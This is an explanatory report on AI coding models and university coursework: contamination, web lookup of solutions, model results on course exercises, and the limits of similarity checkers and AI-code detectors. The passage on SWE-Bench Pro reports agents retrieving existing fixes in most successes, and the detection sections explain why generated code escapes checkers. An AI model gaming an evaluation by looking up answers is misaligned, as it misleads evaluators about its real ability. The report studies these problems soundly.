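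A model that can recite a solution doesn't necessarily do so when given the task. *SWE Atlas* (2026), another set of coding tasks built on open-source projects, compares two models' successful answers with the original human code. It divides the number of added lines that both versions share by the number that appear in either. The average was 0.51 for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 0.35 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and the scores didn't cluster near 1.0, as they would if the models had copied whole solutions. *SWE Atlas* notes that this check can't rule out contamination, since a model can learn the idea of a fix and write new code for it. That kind of contamination would also be the hardest to see in a student's submission.

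Solutions may now enter training data without anyone publishing them. Since 24 April 2026, GitHub has reserved the right to train models on inputs, outputs and code snippets from users on its Free, Pro and Pro+ Copilot plans, unless they opt out. Business and Enterprise customers are exempt. A student on one of the affected plans who uses Copilot on an exercise could pass the README, the scaffold code and a finished answer to GitHub without creating a public repository that a takedown notice could remove.

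### Looking the answer up

An agent with web access can use a solution it was never trained on. It can search for distinctive text from the README, such as the course number or an unusual function name, open a past student's repository, and adapt the code to this year's starter code. If a test fails, it can read another student's version.

*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes three degrees of this problem in tests of AI systems. In the mildest, the URLs in the search results reveal which test the question came from. In the second, pages give away some of the question's context and so narrow the search. In the worst, a page contains both the question and its answer, and the agent only has to copy. A typical repository of past solutions belongs in this last category. Some test designers now consider search the greater danger, and *Tencent WorkBuddy Bench*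 (2026) calls prompts that people can find by web search the contamination path "that matters most".

Hyrax's *63% of Top SWE-Bench Wins Were Lookups, Not Solves* (2026) describes an audit at Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, in which researcher Naman Jain examined 731 transcripts of agents working on SWE-Bench Pro, a successor to SWE-bench Verified. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 Max had retrieved an existing fix in 63 per cent of its successes, either from the web or from the project's stored history. When Cursor deleted the history and cut off the internet, the model's score fell by 14 points.

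Hyrax, which sells software, concludes that buyers had paid for lookup speed instead of reasoning, but the two figures together suggest something milder. For one of the highest-scoring models on the test, 63 per cent of successes must amount to far more than 14 points, so the model could evidently solve many of those tasks without looking anything up. SWE-Bench Pro is also an imperfect measure. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the test in July, after an audit estimated that about 30 per cent of the tasks were broken.

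The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes measures to stop models from looking up solutions. The Center replaces each project's history with a single saved version, hides the original until marking and blocks GitHub's web addresses, but warns that its fixes may be incomplete. Teachers can't impose these conditions on a student's laptop, but they can check their own files. If a teacher makes scaffold code by deleting the answers from a complete solution and then shares the same repository, the answers remain in its history, where an agent can find them without going online.

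Web access doesn't always lead to copying. *Agent2World* (2025) describes a system that searches the web while it writes small simulation programs. A check found that nothing the system retrieved shared a run of ten tokens (words or pieces of words) with the reference answers. That check would miss a solution with renamed variables, and the result may only mean that the answers weren't online. Answers to an exercise that a university has set for ten years usually are online. Removing public copies helps more against searching than against training, since an agent can't open a deleted page, but it can still copy from a single surviving fork.

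## Can models solve exercises whose solutions were never published?

Keeping solutions private would do very little to protect a course if models could solve exercises that were not in their training data. Researchers have tested code generators on university coursework since 2022, but seldom to find out whether they can do this, so for each test readers have to work out what could have been in the model's training data.

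### Results from 2022 to 2024

In *Conversing with Copilot*, Denny, Kumar and Giacaman (2023) tested Copilot on 166 short Python problems in July 2022. They pasted each description into an editor, accepted the first suggestion and ran it against the tests. Copilot solved 79 problems, just under half. The researchers then changed only the English descriptions of the other 87, and Copilot solved 53 of them, about 60 per cent.

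One problem asked for the average length of the strings in a list that contain a given piece of text. Copilot's first answer did nonsensical arithmetic. The researchers added three comment lines telling it to count the matching strings, add up their lengths and divide, and Copilot then wrote a working function. Those comments spelled out the algorithm, so the researchers deserve some of the credit for the 53.

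The problems came from CodeCheck, Horstmann's free online collection, and their solutions are probably online too. At about the same time, Finnie-Ansley and colleagues tested Codex, the model behind Copilot, on exam questions from a private collection. Codex solved 43.5 per cent of the 23 questions at first and 72 per cent after further attempts, according to Savelka, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) in *Can Generative Pre-trained Transformers (GPT) Pass Assessments in Higher Education Programming Courses?*

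Those rates are close to Copilot's 48 and 80 per cent on the public problems, but this is weak evidence that publication made no difference. The 43.5 per cent comes from only 23 questions, so its margin of error is about 20 points either way, and the exam questions may have been easier or harder than CodeCheck's. Still, Codex solved a fair number of questions that had probably never been online.

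Savelka and colleagues tested a later OpenAI model on three Python courses, two assessed by multiple-choice tests and the third by large programming projects. The model failed all three, although the courses run online and some answers may well have been public. For the projects, they gave the autograder's feedback to the model until it got full marks or stopped changing its answer, which is roughly what a coding agent now does on its own. They had to split the eight projects into 69 pieces because the model could read so little text at once.

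Ben Puryear, a student at Gonzaga University in Washington State, and his adviser Gina Sprint had people grade Copilot's answers to introductory computer science and data science assignments. Gonzaga's *AI could pass a Comp Sci course on its own* (2022) reports that the scores ranged from 68 to 95 per cent and that most of the code was unique. Copying is therefore unlikely, but Copilot could still have trained on solutions to the same assignments, and the article does not say whether any were public.

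Dingle and Kruliš (2024), in *Tackling Students' Coding Assignments with LLMs*, tested four models on 559 programming exercises from 17 courses at Charles University in Prague. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 passed every test on 38.5 per cent of the exercises with one attempt and on 55 per cent with five. Its average score, taking the best of five attempts, fell from 86 per cent in the first semester to below 50 per cent by the fourth and below 20 per cent at master's level. Many teachers of first-year courses required 70 per cent on homework, so a student could probably have passed with GPT-4's answers alone.

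Dingle and Kruliš kept the exercise texts off the public web, partly so that future models could not train on them. Their study is therefore the best early evidence on unpublished material, though it isn't conclusive. The exercises came from the university's live autograder, and some students who had solved them may have posted their answers. Teachers had also copied exercises from one another so often that the researchers removed 113 duplicates, and some of the remaining exercises are presumably standard problems with answers elsewhere.

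GPT-4 rarely produced a working program of more than 150 to 200 lines. Given a longer task, it often sketched a solution or solved a simplified version. Dingle and Kruliš therefore suggested that worried teachers put more weight on larger projects. That was sensible advice in early 2024, but coding agents have since undermined it.

### Beginners' coursework in 2026

In *Low Effort, High Grades?*, Chen, Eggl and colleagues imitated a student who wants a good grade for no work. They gave six widely used chat models 24 real assignment questions from the University of Illinois and submitted the answers unedited. All six models, even GPT-4o from 2024, scored 100 per cent on the code-writing tasks. There were only four such tasks, all from an introductory course, and their solutions may have been public.

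In *Revisiting the Performance of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Introductory Object-Oriented Programming Assessments*, Lepp and Kaimre (2026) evaluated generative AI on two programming tests and the final exam from a first-year Java course at the University of Tartu in Estonia. In each test, students have 105 minutes to write a program with several interacting classes, for instance to manage laptop and tablet rentals. The exam has thirteen short questions and one long one, and students may not run code during it.

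The researchers chose the five chat systems that students said they used most. They pasted in the original Estonian text with no further instructions and kept only the first answer. The course instructor graded the answers under the same scheme as students' work, which gives zero to a program that does not compile. Each system did three versions of each test and ten exam questions from each topic set. Copilot here means Microsoft 365 Copilot, a general assistant, not GitHub's programming tool.

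| | Test 1 (of 16) | Test 2 (of 16) | Exam (of 33) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.2 | 15.75 | 15.00 | 31.01 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.00 | 10.67 | 30.95 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.75 | 15.67 | 29.50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.00 | 16.00 | 30.73 |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | 10.67 | 16.00 | 29.49 |
| Students, average | 14.61 | 13.39 | 26.90 |
| Students, median | 15.70 | 14.75 | 27.33 |
| ChatGPT in 2025 | 14.65 | 12.13 | 23.82 |
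| Copilot in 2025 | 15.85 | 14.87 | 27.13 |

Each score of 10.67 is due to a single program that did not compile. Claude left out an import statement, and Copilot got some quotation marks wrong. With those errors fixed, both systems would have averaged more than 15.5. Either error would have shown up the first time a coding agent ran the program.

The systems' lead over students is smaller than the averages suggest, because a few very low marks pull the student average down. On the first test, ChatGPT scored 15.75, almost the same as the median student's 15.7. On the exam, all five systems beat the median, but none reached the top tenth of students.

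The remaining errors were mostly conceptual. In Java, an interface lists methods for a class to provide. Four of the five systems answered that a class must declare an interface merely because it has a method with the same name as one of the interface's methods. When a question asked for every valid answer, the systems often gave just one. They also did badly at matching code to a picture of its output. Their mistakes in the programming tests were smaller, such as not specifying a file's encoding, for which ChatGPT lost a quarter of a point.

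Lepp and Kaimre do not say whether old tests or solutions were public. A course taught in Estonian to about 300 students a year has probably left fewer of them online than Berkeley's data structures course, but that is a guess. The researchers may also have exposed the tasks by giving them to ChatGPT and Copilot in 2025, since companies sometimes train models on users' conversations. That exposure is unlikely to explain much, because Claude, DeepSeek and Gemini did about as well without having been in the 2025 study.

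### Agents that take whole courses

In February 2026, Advait Paliwal offered students a bot called Einstein that would do all their coursework. It logged into Canvas, the software many universities use to run their courses, and did the assignments there, according to 404 Media's *What’s the Point of School When AI Can Do Your Homework?*. Paliwal argued that education had turned into "credentialism", according to Academica's *Agentic AI tool sparks debate on the creation of higher ed models*, which summarizes an Inside Higher Ed article. According to a note from the same article, reproduced by the UCLA Faculty Association (2026), Paliwal took the website down after Canvas's owner sent him a cease-and-desist letter.

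The journalist Lila Shroff tried the AI tool Einstein on a free online statistics course for The Atlantic. Jacobs reports in *Hooked on AI* that it finished all eight modules and seven quizzes in under an hour with a perfect score. It took one quiz fifteen times. The course was open to anyone, so answers may have been online, and unlimited attempts would help even a weak model. The test is therefore poor evidence about unpublished exercises. Shroff hardly looked at the course website, though, which shows how little effort delegating a course can take.

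### Operating systems and compilers

Large projects are a harder test, and teachers find them the most work to replace. *CSBench*, a 2026 collection of 100 tasks from open courses at universities such as MIT, Berkeley and Stanford, includes 48 on systems topics such as operating systems, networks and databases. The model gets a specification and scaffold code, and solves a task only if every test passes. The reference solutions change about 900 lines on average.

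GPT-5.2 did best overall, solving 55.5 per cent of the tasks. It solved 94 per cent of the data structures and algorithms tasks but only 36 per cent of the systems tasks, on which Gemini 3 Pro did best with 41 per cent. GPT-5.2 solved the one compiler task in one run out of four, and Gemini and Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 never solved it.

Past solutions to courses like these are among the most widely published, yet the models failed most of the systems tasks. Having public solutions in the training data is evidently not enough for a model to complete a long project. The tests may have understated what agents could do, since they allowed at most fifty rounds of work per task. In *ProjDevBench* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), agents took an average of 138 turns per project.

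Lu and colleagues gave six coding agents 20 projects from a website that marks undergraduate programming coursework. Passing the tests counted for 80 per cent of the score, and a review of whether the code followed the rules counted for the rest. The best combination of agent and model, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5, scored 77.85 out of 100. The website accepted 27 per cent of all submissions as fully correct. Agents could resubmit, so they probably finished a larger share of the projects eventually.

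Agents seemed to do better when given scaffold code. Counting only test results, Codex with GPT-5 scored 79 on projects that came with part of the code and 69 on projects it had to build from scratch, while Google's Gemini agent fell from 75 to 36. But the projects built from scratch may have been harder. Some students' solutions to these projects could be public. Experts rewrote the project descriptions, which makes recitation less likely, but a model could still recognise a familiar project.

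Students at the University of Maryland complete a small teaching operating system called GeekOS. In slides for the course, Pugh (2026) reported that he and a colleague had each completed the projects with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Claude typed all the code but made mistakes and needed suggestions from people who knew how to use it. Pugh deliberately avoided learning much about operating systems during his first run.

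GeekOS is an old, freely available system, and solutions to its projects are very probably online. Claude also found long-standing bugs in the code that the course gives students, which it is unlikely to have recalled from training data unless an earlier student had published a fix. This evidence comes from two expert users' experiences of a single course, so it is a poor guide to what a struggling student could achieve.

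More recent work covers much larger programs than course projects. *TinyMonOS* (2026) presents an operating system written entirely by AI and built with a compiler that AI also wrote. It also describes Anthropic's C compiler, which sixteen agents wrote in nearly 2,000 sessions for about $20,000 and which can build the Linux kernel. Operating systems and compilers are thoroughly documented in public, so neither project shows what an agent would do with an unfamiliar design. *TinyMonOS* supports the earlier point about visible tests, since its main lesson is that a complete test suite lets an agent measure its own progress.

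### The missing experiment

None of these studies compares equally hard exercises with and without public solutions, and no other study seems to have done so. Two projects have some of what such a comparison needs. *Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* has 34 coding tasks based on real changes to open-source software and 46 with no original solution to copy, 22 of them set in invented projects. *SysEduBench*, from sys-intelligence, tests agents on real university systems labs and keeps some course material in a private repository. Either project could report separate scores for public and private tasks, but a gap might only mean that one group of tasks was harder.

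A cleaner test would use new exercises written in pairs. One exercise might ask for code that rotates a list by a given number of places, and the other for code that swaps neighbouring elements. Volunteers would solve both under supervision, to keep the questions out of chatbots, and their results would show whether the two were equally hard. The researchers would then toss a coin to choose which exercise to publish in ordinary repositories, along with its README and perhaps a hundred of the volunteers' solutions. They would keep the other offline.

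They would then have to wait for a model whose training cutoff fell well after publication, and test it alongside an older one that could have seen neither exercise. If P is the success rate on the published exercises and U the rate on the unpublished ones, the effect of publication is:

```
(P_new − U_new) − (P_old − U_old)
```

Suppose the older model solves 70 per cent of the exercises with published solutions and 68 per cent of the others, while the newer one solves 92 and 85 per cent. The newer model does seven points better on the exercises with published solutions, but the older model already did two points better on them before the solutions were published, which leaves an effect of five points. Running each model with and without web access would separate what it learned in training from what it can look up.

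The experiment would have to be large. For two independent groups of exercises, the usual formula for the number needed in each group is:

```
n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²
```

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, and 7.84 corresponds to an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. Distinguishing 95 per cent from 90 per cent would take about 430 exercises in each group, and distinguishing 60 per cent from 40 per cent would take 94. Pairing would reduce these numbers somewhat, but an effect would still be hard to detect with short exercises that current models nearly always solve. Projects that they solve about half the time would be better, although writing 94 pairs of them would be a lot of work.

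A teacher can run a small version of this test in an afternoon by writing a new exercise about as hard as an old one and giving both to an agent a few times with web access off. If the agent solves the new exercise every time, it probably didn't need the old solutions to solve the old one. Using an account whose provider does not train on conversations helps keep the new exercise private.

### How much the public copies can still explain

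Even without the experiment, we can bound the share of a model's successes that public solutions explain. If a model solves a reused exercise with probability *r* and an equally hard unpublished one with probability *u*, public solutions account for a fraction (*r* − *u*) / *r* of its successes on reused exercises. Since *r* cannot exceed 1, that fraction is at most 1 − *u*. If a model solves 90 per cent of comparable unpublished exercises, for example, public solutions account for at most a tenth of its successes on the reused ones.

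For first-year coursework, *u* now seems to be at least that high. Apart from the two programs that did not compile, the Tartu systems averaged at least 15 out of 16 on both tests, and the tasks were probably not widely published. Marks only roughly measure how many exercises a system solves, and the argument would be weaker if the Tartu tasks had leaked. Still, public copies probably explain less than a tenth of a current model's success on a beginners' exercise. They could have explained more than half in 2022, when Codex solved 43.5 per cent of private exam questions at the first attempt.

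For large projects, the answer depends much more on whether the agent can search. Late-2025 models often failed on projects whose solutions were public, so training on those solutions cannot have helped them much. An agent that can open a past student's finished repository has much less left to do, and the public copies could account for most of its success. Withdrawing them would have helped most with the agents of early 2026, which could not reliably finish such projects on their own. Withdrawing them helps less as models improve, and Christian Kästner, who teaches software engineering at Carnegie Mellon, has already found that agents can do all of his assignments.

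Models can solve new exercises largely because they have trained on other public code, including answers to thousands of similar exercises at other universities. Even if a department withdrew every copy of its own solutions, models could still train on the rest.

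## Why do generated answers pass as students' own?

Teachers who can't keep exercises away from code generators may still try to recognise generated answers with two kinds of software. Similarity checkers compare submissions with one another and with known sources, such as past solutions. They are good at finding copies, but a generated answer usually isn't a copy of anything they can compare it with. AI-code detectors estimate from the code alone whether a model wrote it, but they make too many mistakes, especially on the short programs that beginners write.

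### How MOSS finds a copy

The best-known similarity checker is MOSS (Measure of Software Similarity), a free internet service that Alex Aiken developed in 1994. Schleimer, Wilkerson and Aiken, in *Winnowing*, published its method in 2003. Suppose a student hands in this correct answer to the list-reversal exercise:

```python
    result = []
    for i in range(len(items) - 1, -1, -1):
        result.append(items[i])
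    return result
```

Another student hands in the generated loop shown earlier:

```python
    result = []
    for item in items:
        result.insert(0, item)
    return result
```

MOSS first removes differences that don't matter. In program code these include spacing and the names of variables, so it can replace every variable name with the same letter. The exact rules vary from language to language, but the two answers might end up like this:

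```
student:    V=[]forVinrange(len(V)-1,-1,-1):V.append(V[V])returnV
generator:  V=[]forVinV:V.insert(0,V)returnV
```

If a classmate copies the first program and renames `result` to `flipped` and `i` to `pos`, the copy still turns into the same string as the original, so the renaming doesn't hide the copying.

MOSS then cuts each string into overlapping pieces of a fixed length, *k*. With *k* = 12, the student's first piece is `V=[]forVinra`, the next is `=[]forVinran`, and the 53 characters give 42 pieces. A hash function turns each piece into a number. Identical pieces always give the same number, and different pieces almost never do.

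To save space, MOSS keeps only a sample of each file's numbers, called fingerprints. It slides a window along the numbers and keeps the smallest number in each window. If it kept every fourth number instead, one extra character at the start of a file would shift all the positions and a copy would no longer match. The worked example in *Winnowing* has 17 numbers, starting with 77, 74, 42, 17 and 98, and a window of four. The first window contains 77, 74, 42 and 17, so MOSS keeps the 17. The smallest number in the next two windows is the same 17, so they add nothing. By the end, five fingerprints represent the 17 numbers.

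Two files that share a long passage contain the same windows there, so they get the same fingerprints for it wherever it appears in each file. With pieces of length *k* and windows of *w* numbers, MOSS always detects a shared run of at least *w* + *k* − 1 characters (15 in this example) and ignores shared runs shorter than *k*. It then looks up each file's fingerprints in an index of all the files, ranks the pairs by how many they share, and shows the matching passages. A teacher can also submit the scaffold code so that MOSS ignores matches with it.

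The classmate's renamed copy shares every fingerprint with the original, while the generator's answer shares none. The longest runs it shares with the student's program are `V=[]forVin` (ten characters) and `)returnV` (eight), both too short to count. Lowering *k* to 8 would produce matches, but almost every Python function that builds a list in a loop contains those two fragments, so honest students would match one another too. In informal tests, Schleimer and colleagues found a sharp threshold for *k* for each type of document, and slightly smaller values produced significant numbers of obvious false matches.

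JPlag, another widely used checker, compares the structure of programs. Such tools reduce each program to a sequence of elements, such as the start of a loop or an assignment, and leave out names, data types and values (Maisch, Schmid and colleagues, 2026, *Same Same But Different*). They also discard matches below a minimum length, so a fresh solution to a short exercise escapes JPlag for much the same reason. Maisch and colleagues point out that similarity checkers were adequate as long as disguising a copy took more effort than doing the exercise, and that automatic disguising tools have changed this. Students who use a code generator have no copy to disguise.

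### Generated code in a MOSS test

Biderman and Raff (2022), in *Fooling MOSS Detection with Pretrained Language Models*, tested whether this reasoning holds in practice. They used GPT-J, a free model much weaker than Codex, on seven beginners' exercises in Java. The easiest was to print "Welcome to Java" five times, and the hardest was to add up the diagonal of a table of numbers. The exercises came from a plagiarism-research collection that contained, for each exercise, an original solution, 15 solutions that teaching assistants had written independently, and about fifty deliberate plagiarisms of the original with increasing amounts of disguise.

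The researchers pasted each exercise into GPT-J, adding only the word "Java", and collected 15 outputs per exercise, or 105 in all. More than half (56) weren't code, four were in C, nine were wrong and five solved only part of the problem. The researchers judged the other 31 correct, though they allowed light repairs, such as adding a missing import or fixing a syntax error. Eleven of the 31 needed no editing, and these covered five of the seven exercises. GPT-J never solved the exercise that asked for a table converting miles to kilometres.

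The MOSS scores below measure similarity to the original solution. They run from 0 to 1, and the original compared with itself scores 1.

| Exercise | Copy with renamed variables | Independent solution | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Print a line five times | 1.000 | 0.512 | 0.691 |
| Area and volume of a cylinder | 0.836 | 0.811 | 0.492 |
| Body mass index | 0.874 | 0.872 | 0.573 |
| Reverse the digits of a number | 0.588 | 0.440 | 0.440 |
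| Reverse ten numbers | 0.890 | 0.644 | 0.266 |
| Sum of a diagonal | 0.881 | 0.798 | 0.669 |

GPT-J's answers were no more similar to the original than independent solutions were, except on the exercise of printing one line five times, which leaves little room for variety. None stood out as likely plagiarism, and a teacher checking for copies would have found the teaching assistants' solutions more suspicious.

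Knowing what GPT-J's answers looked like didn't help much either. MOSS did not rate them as notably similar to one another, and a clustering algorithm failed to separate them from the human solutions. Many of GPT-J's programs did lie in an area of their own on a map of the MOSS scores, which hints at a difference, but Biderman and Raff caution that the independent solutions all came from one course and don't cover everything an honest student might write. The evidence that GPT-J's programs are hard to tell from students' work is also thin, because it comes from 31 programs by one early model.

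They also searched GPT-J's training data for runs of 20 or more tokens matching the exercises or the generated code, and found none. This rules out long word-for-word copying, though not a memorised solution with different variable names. When a model does reproduce a published solution, a similarity checker can catch it only if the teacher has included that solution in the comparison.

GPT-J's main weakness as a cheating tool in 2022 was that most of its output was useless. Current models rarely fail on exercises like these, but their output can still look unlike students' work. Dickey's review cites experiments in which ChatGPT's programs often resembled students' submissions less than those submissions resembled one another. It also cites a 2024 study of an introductory course in which students moved from copying on sites such as Chegg to generating code after ChatGPT came out. A checker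 that compares submissions with old solutions therefore checks a source that fewer students use.

Generated answers can also resemble each other. According to *Evaluating Software Plagiarism Detection in the Age of AI* (2025), similarity checkers can give suspiciously high scores to programs from the same model. If two students use the same tool for the same exercise, a checker such as MOSS may therefore report a match. To the teacher, this would look like one student copying from the other, even if they worked separately.

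### Why short exercises are the hardest case

There are only a few sensible ways to reverse a list. A student can walk backwards through it, insert each element at the front of a new list, or copy the list and swap elements from the two ends. Otherwise, solutions differ mostly in their variable names, which similarity checkers ignore on purpose. In Biderman and Raff's table, independent solutions for body mass index scored 0.872, almost the same as the 0.874 for renamed copies.

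Dickey cites a stronger example, a 2024 analysis by Hicks and colleagues. On some problems with solutions of about ten lines, MOSS flagged 93 per cent of submissions as similar, although there was no evidence of cheating. No similarity threshold is useful there, because a low one makes nearly everyone a suspect and a high one singles out only identical files. Instructors often respond by pursuing blatant cases and ignoring any that a student could plausibly explain, which includes almost any generated ten-line function.

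Generated code is also hard to tell from students' code because students learn from much the same exercises, textbooks and tutorials that models train on, and their programs resemble that material. The `insert(0, item)` loop above could have come from a model, a tutorial or a student who had just learnt about `insert`.

A short program also contains little evidence of any kind. Suppose each word in a program adds, on average, a small amount *m* to the evidence that a model wrote it, compared with a human program, and that this amount varies randomly with a standard deviation of *s*. Over *n* words the evidence grows to *n* × *m*, but the random variation grows only to *s* × √*n*. The separation between generated and human programs is then:

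```
separation = √n × m / s
```

A program of 500 words is 25 times as long as the 20-word list-reversal loop, so the separation is five times as large. If the scores follow bell curves, and those of human and generated 500-word programs are three standard deviations apart, a detector that wrongly flags 5 per cent of human programs will catch about 91 per cent of the generated ones. At the length of the loop, the separation drops to 0.6 and the detector will catch about 15 per cent. Real words aren't independent of one another, so these figures are only an illustration, but they show why a good result on whole files is weak evidence of how a detector will do on a beginner's exercise. Some detectors don't accept short programs. DetectGPT, for example, needs at least 100 words.

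### Detectors that measure predictability

Many AI-code detectors run a language model over a finished program and check how probable each word is according to the model, on the assumption that generated text is more predictable than human writing. This works to some extent for essays. But the rules of a programming language dictate much of any program, and beginners' programs are especially conventional, so a student's own code can look predictable too.

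Pan, Shin and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing AI Detectors in Identifying AI-Generated Code*, tested five detectors of the time, which had mostly been built for prose. They gathered 5,069 Python problems with human solutions from Kaggle, LeetCode and the education site Quescol, and had ChatGPT solve the same problems. These are the results for ChatGPT's answers to the unaltered problems:

| Detector | Human programs flagged as AI | ChatGPT programs flagged as AI | Accuracy |
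|---|---|---|---|
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.2% | 49.7% |
| GPT-2 Detector | 8.7% | 9.6% | 50.4% |
| DetectGPT | 72.4% | 70.3% | 48.9% |
| GLTR | 35.4% | 36.2% | 50.4% |
| Sapling | 52.2% | 73.3% | 60.6% |

ChatGPT wrote half the programs, so random guessing would be 50 per cent accurate. The first four detectors flagged human and generated programs at nearly the same rate, so a flag was almost no evidence that ChatGPT had written a program. They differed only in how often they flagged programs. GPTZero classified almost everything as human-written, while DetectGPT flagged nearly three-quarters of the human-written programs. Sapling did better but still flagged half of them.

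Small variations in the request or in the resulting code also changed the results. GLTR's accuracy ranged from 48 to 77 per cent across the 13 variants that Pan and colleagues tried. These findings are out of date for the products themselves, but a 2026 test described below found that detectors relying on predictability alone do no better on recent models.

### Detectors that learn a style

Other detectors learn from labelled examples of human and generated code to recognise features of style, such as how often a program has comments, how long its names are and where its blank lines fall. *Detecting ChatGPT-Generated Code Submissions in a CS1 Course Using Machine Learning Models* (2024) reports that detectors trained on student programs from an introductory course and ChatGPT's answers to the same assignments were right more than 90 per cent of the time.

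An accuracy of 90 per cent could still mean wrongly flagging one honest student in ten. The detectors had also been trained on how one model and one group of students answered a particular set of assignments, an advantage few teachers could give them. A teacher who writes a new exercise would have to collect answers known to be written by humans and retrain the detector, and answers written at home can no longer be assumed to be human.

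For *MultiAIGCD*, Demirok, Kutlu and Mergen (2025) collected 800 programming problems, more than 32,000 human programs from before the current coding tools became common, and more than 121,000 programs from six models in Java, Python and Go. Three detectors performed well on code from models absent from their training data, but their accuracy dropped substantially when the programming language changed. Accuracy was also significantly lower when a model had only repaired a person's faulty program. This matters in teaching because asking a chatbot to fix an error is one of the easiest ways to use it. The faulty list-reversal loop described earlier needs only one change, and nothing in the finished file shows who suggested it.

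*AICD Bench* (2026), a larger comparison with two million samples from 77 code generators in nine languages, also found that detectors generalised poorly to new languages, new kinds of code and new families of models. They did especially badly on programs written partly by a person and partly by a model.

Style can also mislead a detector about a particular student. *UCSC-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (2026), an entry in a competition for detecting generated code, describes an error in each direction. The detector classified a person's one-line function as generated because it was unusually concise and had no comments, and it classified a GPT-4 function as human-written because the code read like a tutorial. A student who writes tersely could be flagged on exercise after exercise.

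### Detection rates in 2026

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Files*, tested detectors against code from recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. Their own detector uses two copies of a small language model, one adjusted to human code and the other to generated code. For each word or symbol in a file, it compares the probabilities that the two copies assign:

```
score = ln(probability from AI copy) − ln(probability from human copy)
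```

If the copy adjusted to generated code gives a word a probability of 0.4 and the other gives it 0.2, the word's score is ln 2, or about 0.69. The detector averages the scores over the file and flags it if the average is above a threshold. Comparing two copies cancels out how predictable the code is in general, which had caused errors in the older detectors.

Xu and colleagues set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 1 per cent of the human files in the test. A false positive, a student's own work flagged as copied or generated, can lead to a misconduct case, so it is right to require a low rate. Their own detector caught between 74 and 80 per cent of the files that a model had written completely. The six detectors that relied on predictability caught at most 1 per cent of those files, no better than flagging at random.

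The results were much worse for mixed files. The new detector caught 31 per cent of human-written files that a model had reorganised, 12 per cent of files that a person had started and a model had completed, and 6 per cent of files in which a model had filled gaps. Other versions of the detector caught up to 25 per cent of the completed files and 11 per cent of those with filled gaps. Students produce mixed files when they use a completion tool or let an agent fill the gaps in scaffold code.

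The files came from public repositories, not students, and Xu and colleagues describe their figures as an upper bound on what a detector would achieve in use. Small changes to the text of a file also weaken detection. Removing one superficial feature that had no effect on what the programs did cut the average share of AI-involved files that the detector caught from 47 to 21 per cent.

The detector also did much worse on code from a collection it had not trained on. On DroidCollection, a separate set of human and generated programs, the best version caught 14.5 per cent of the generated programs at the same false-positive rate. After training on that collection, it caught 94 per cent. Much of what a detector learns is evidently specific to how its training examples were put together, which probably also explains the high scores on a single course.

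To check for false positives on human code, Xu and colleagues ran the detector's four versions on 19,445 files from repositories created before 2022. With the threshold unchanged, the versions flagged between 0.55 and 0.81 per cent of the files. These rates are encouraging, but they differed by programming language. The simplest version flagged 0.28 per cent of Java files, 0.33 per cent of Python files and 1.42 per cent of PHP files. Another version flagged 0.13 per cent of Python files and 2.21 per cent of C files. With that version, a department that applied one threshold to everyone would accuse honest students in its C course about 17 times as often as those in its Python course.

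Tools that highlight suspicious lines deserve particular caution. The version that judges individual lines flagged 17 per cent of the lines in the same human-written files. A teacher would see about one line in six of an honest student's program marked as generated, and could mistake this for detailed proof.

### What is a flag worth?

Even when a detector's error rates are known, the chance that a flag is correct depends on how many students used a code generator. Suppose a course has 500 students, and a detector flags 80 per cent of generated answers and wrongly flags 5 per cent of answers that students wrote themselves. These rates are optimistic for a short exercise.

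| | 45% used a generator | 10% used a generator |
|---|---|---|
| Students who used one | 225 | 50 |
| Of these, flagged | 180 | 40 |
| Of these, missed | 45 | 10 |
| Other students wrongly flagged | about 14 | about 23 |
| Share of flags that are right | 93% | 64% |

The general formula, with *d* for the detection rate, *f* for the false-positive rate and *u* for the share of students who used a generator, is:

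```
share of flags that are right = d × u / (d × u + f × (1 − u))
```

The detector is the same in both columns, but more than a third of the accusations in the second are false. The share of false accusations is higher in more honest classes, because more of the students are innocent. The teacher also doesn't know *u*, which is a large part of what the detector was supposed to reveal.

If a detector flags a share *F* of the class, the estimate of *u* is (*F* − *f*) / (*d* − *f*). In the first column *F* is 38.75 per cent, so the estimate is 45 per cent. A detector could therefore be more useful for estimating how common generated answers are than for deciding who handed them in. But the estimate needs error rates that hold for that course and exercise, and these rates transfer badly.

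A stricter threshold doesn't solve the problem either, because the detector then catches fewer generated answers. For files that a model had completed, Xu and colleagues measured a detection rate of 12 per cent at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. At those rates, if 50 of the 500 students had used a model this way, the detector would flag about six of them and four or five of the others. Only 57 per cent of its flags would be right, and it would miss 44 of the 50.

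False positives also add up over a term. With a 5 per cent false-positive rate and ten exercises, the chance that an honest student is flagged at least once is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent, if the errors are independent. They probably aren't, because a student's style stays much the same. Fewer honest students would then be flagged, but the same ones would be flagged repeatedly, and a teacher might easily mistake the repeated flags for confirmation of cheating.

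MOSS produces false matches too, but the teacher can examine them. According to the service's page, *A System for Detecting Software Similarity*, its scores are not proof of plagiarism, and a person must look at the matching code and decide whether the case stands on its own. The teacher can compare the two files, and the student can explain why they match. An AI-code detector gives a score but no original to compare with, so a student who wrote the program cannot disprove the score from the program alone. Any further evidence has to come from outside the finished code, for example from earlier saved versions.

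## Does the record of how the code was written show who wrote it?

A commit history, the sequence of saved versions of a student's code, can show things that the finished file doesn't. Two students could hand in identical files for the list-reversal exercise but have different histories. One history might contain the loop that stops one step too early, then the same loop with a `print` line inside it, then a wrong guess at the end value, and finally the correct value, -1. The other might contain the scaffold code and, two minutes later, the complete function.

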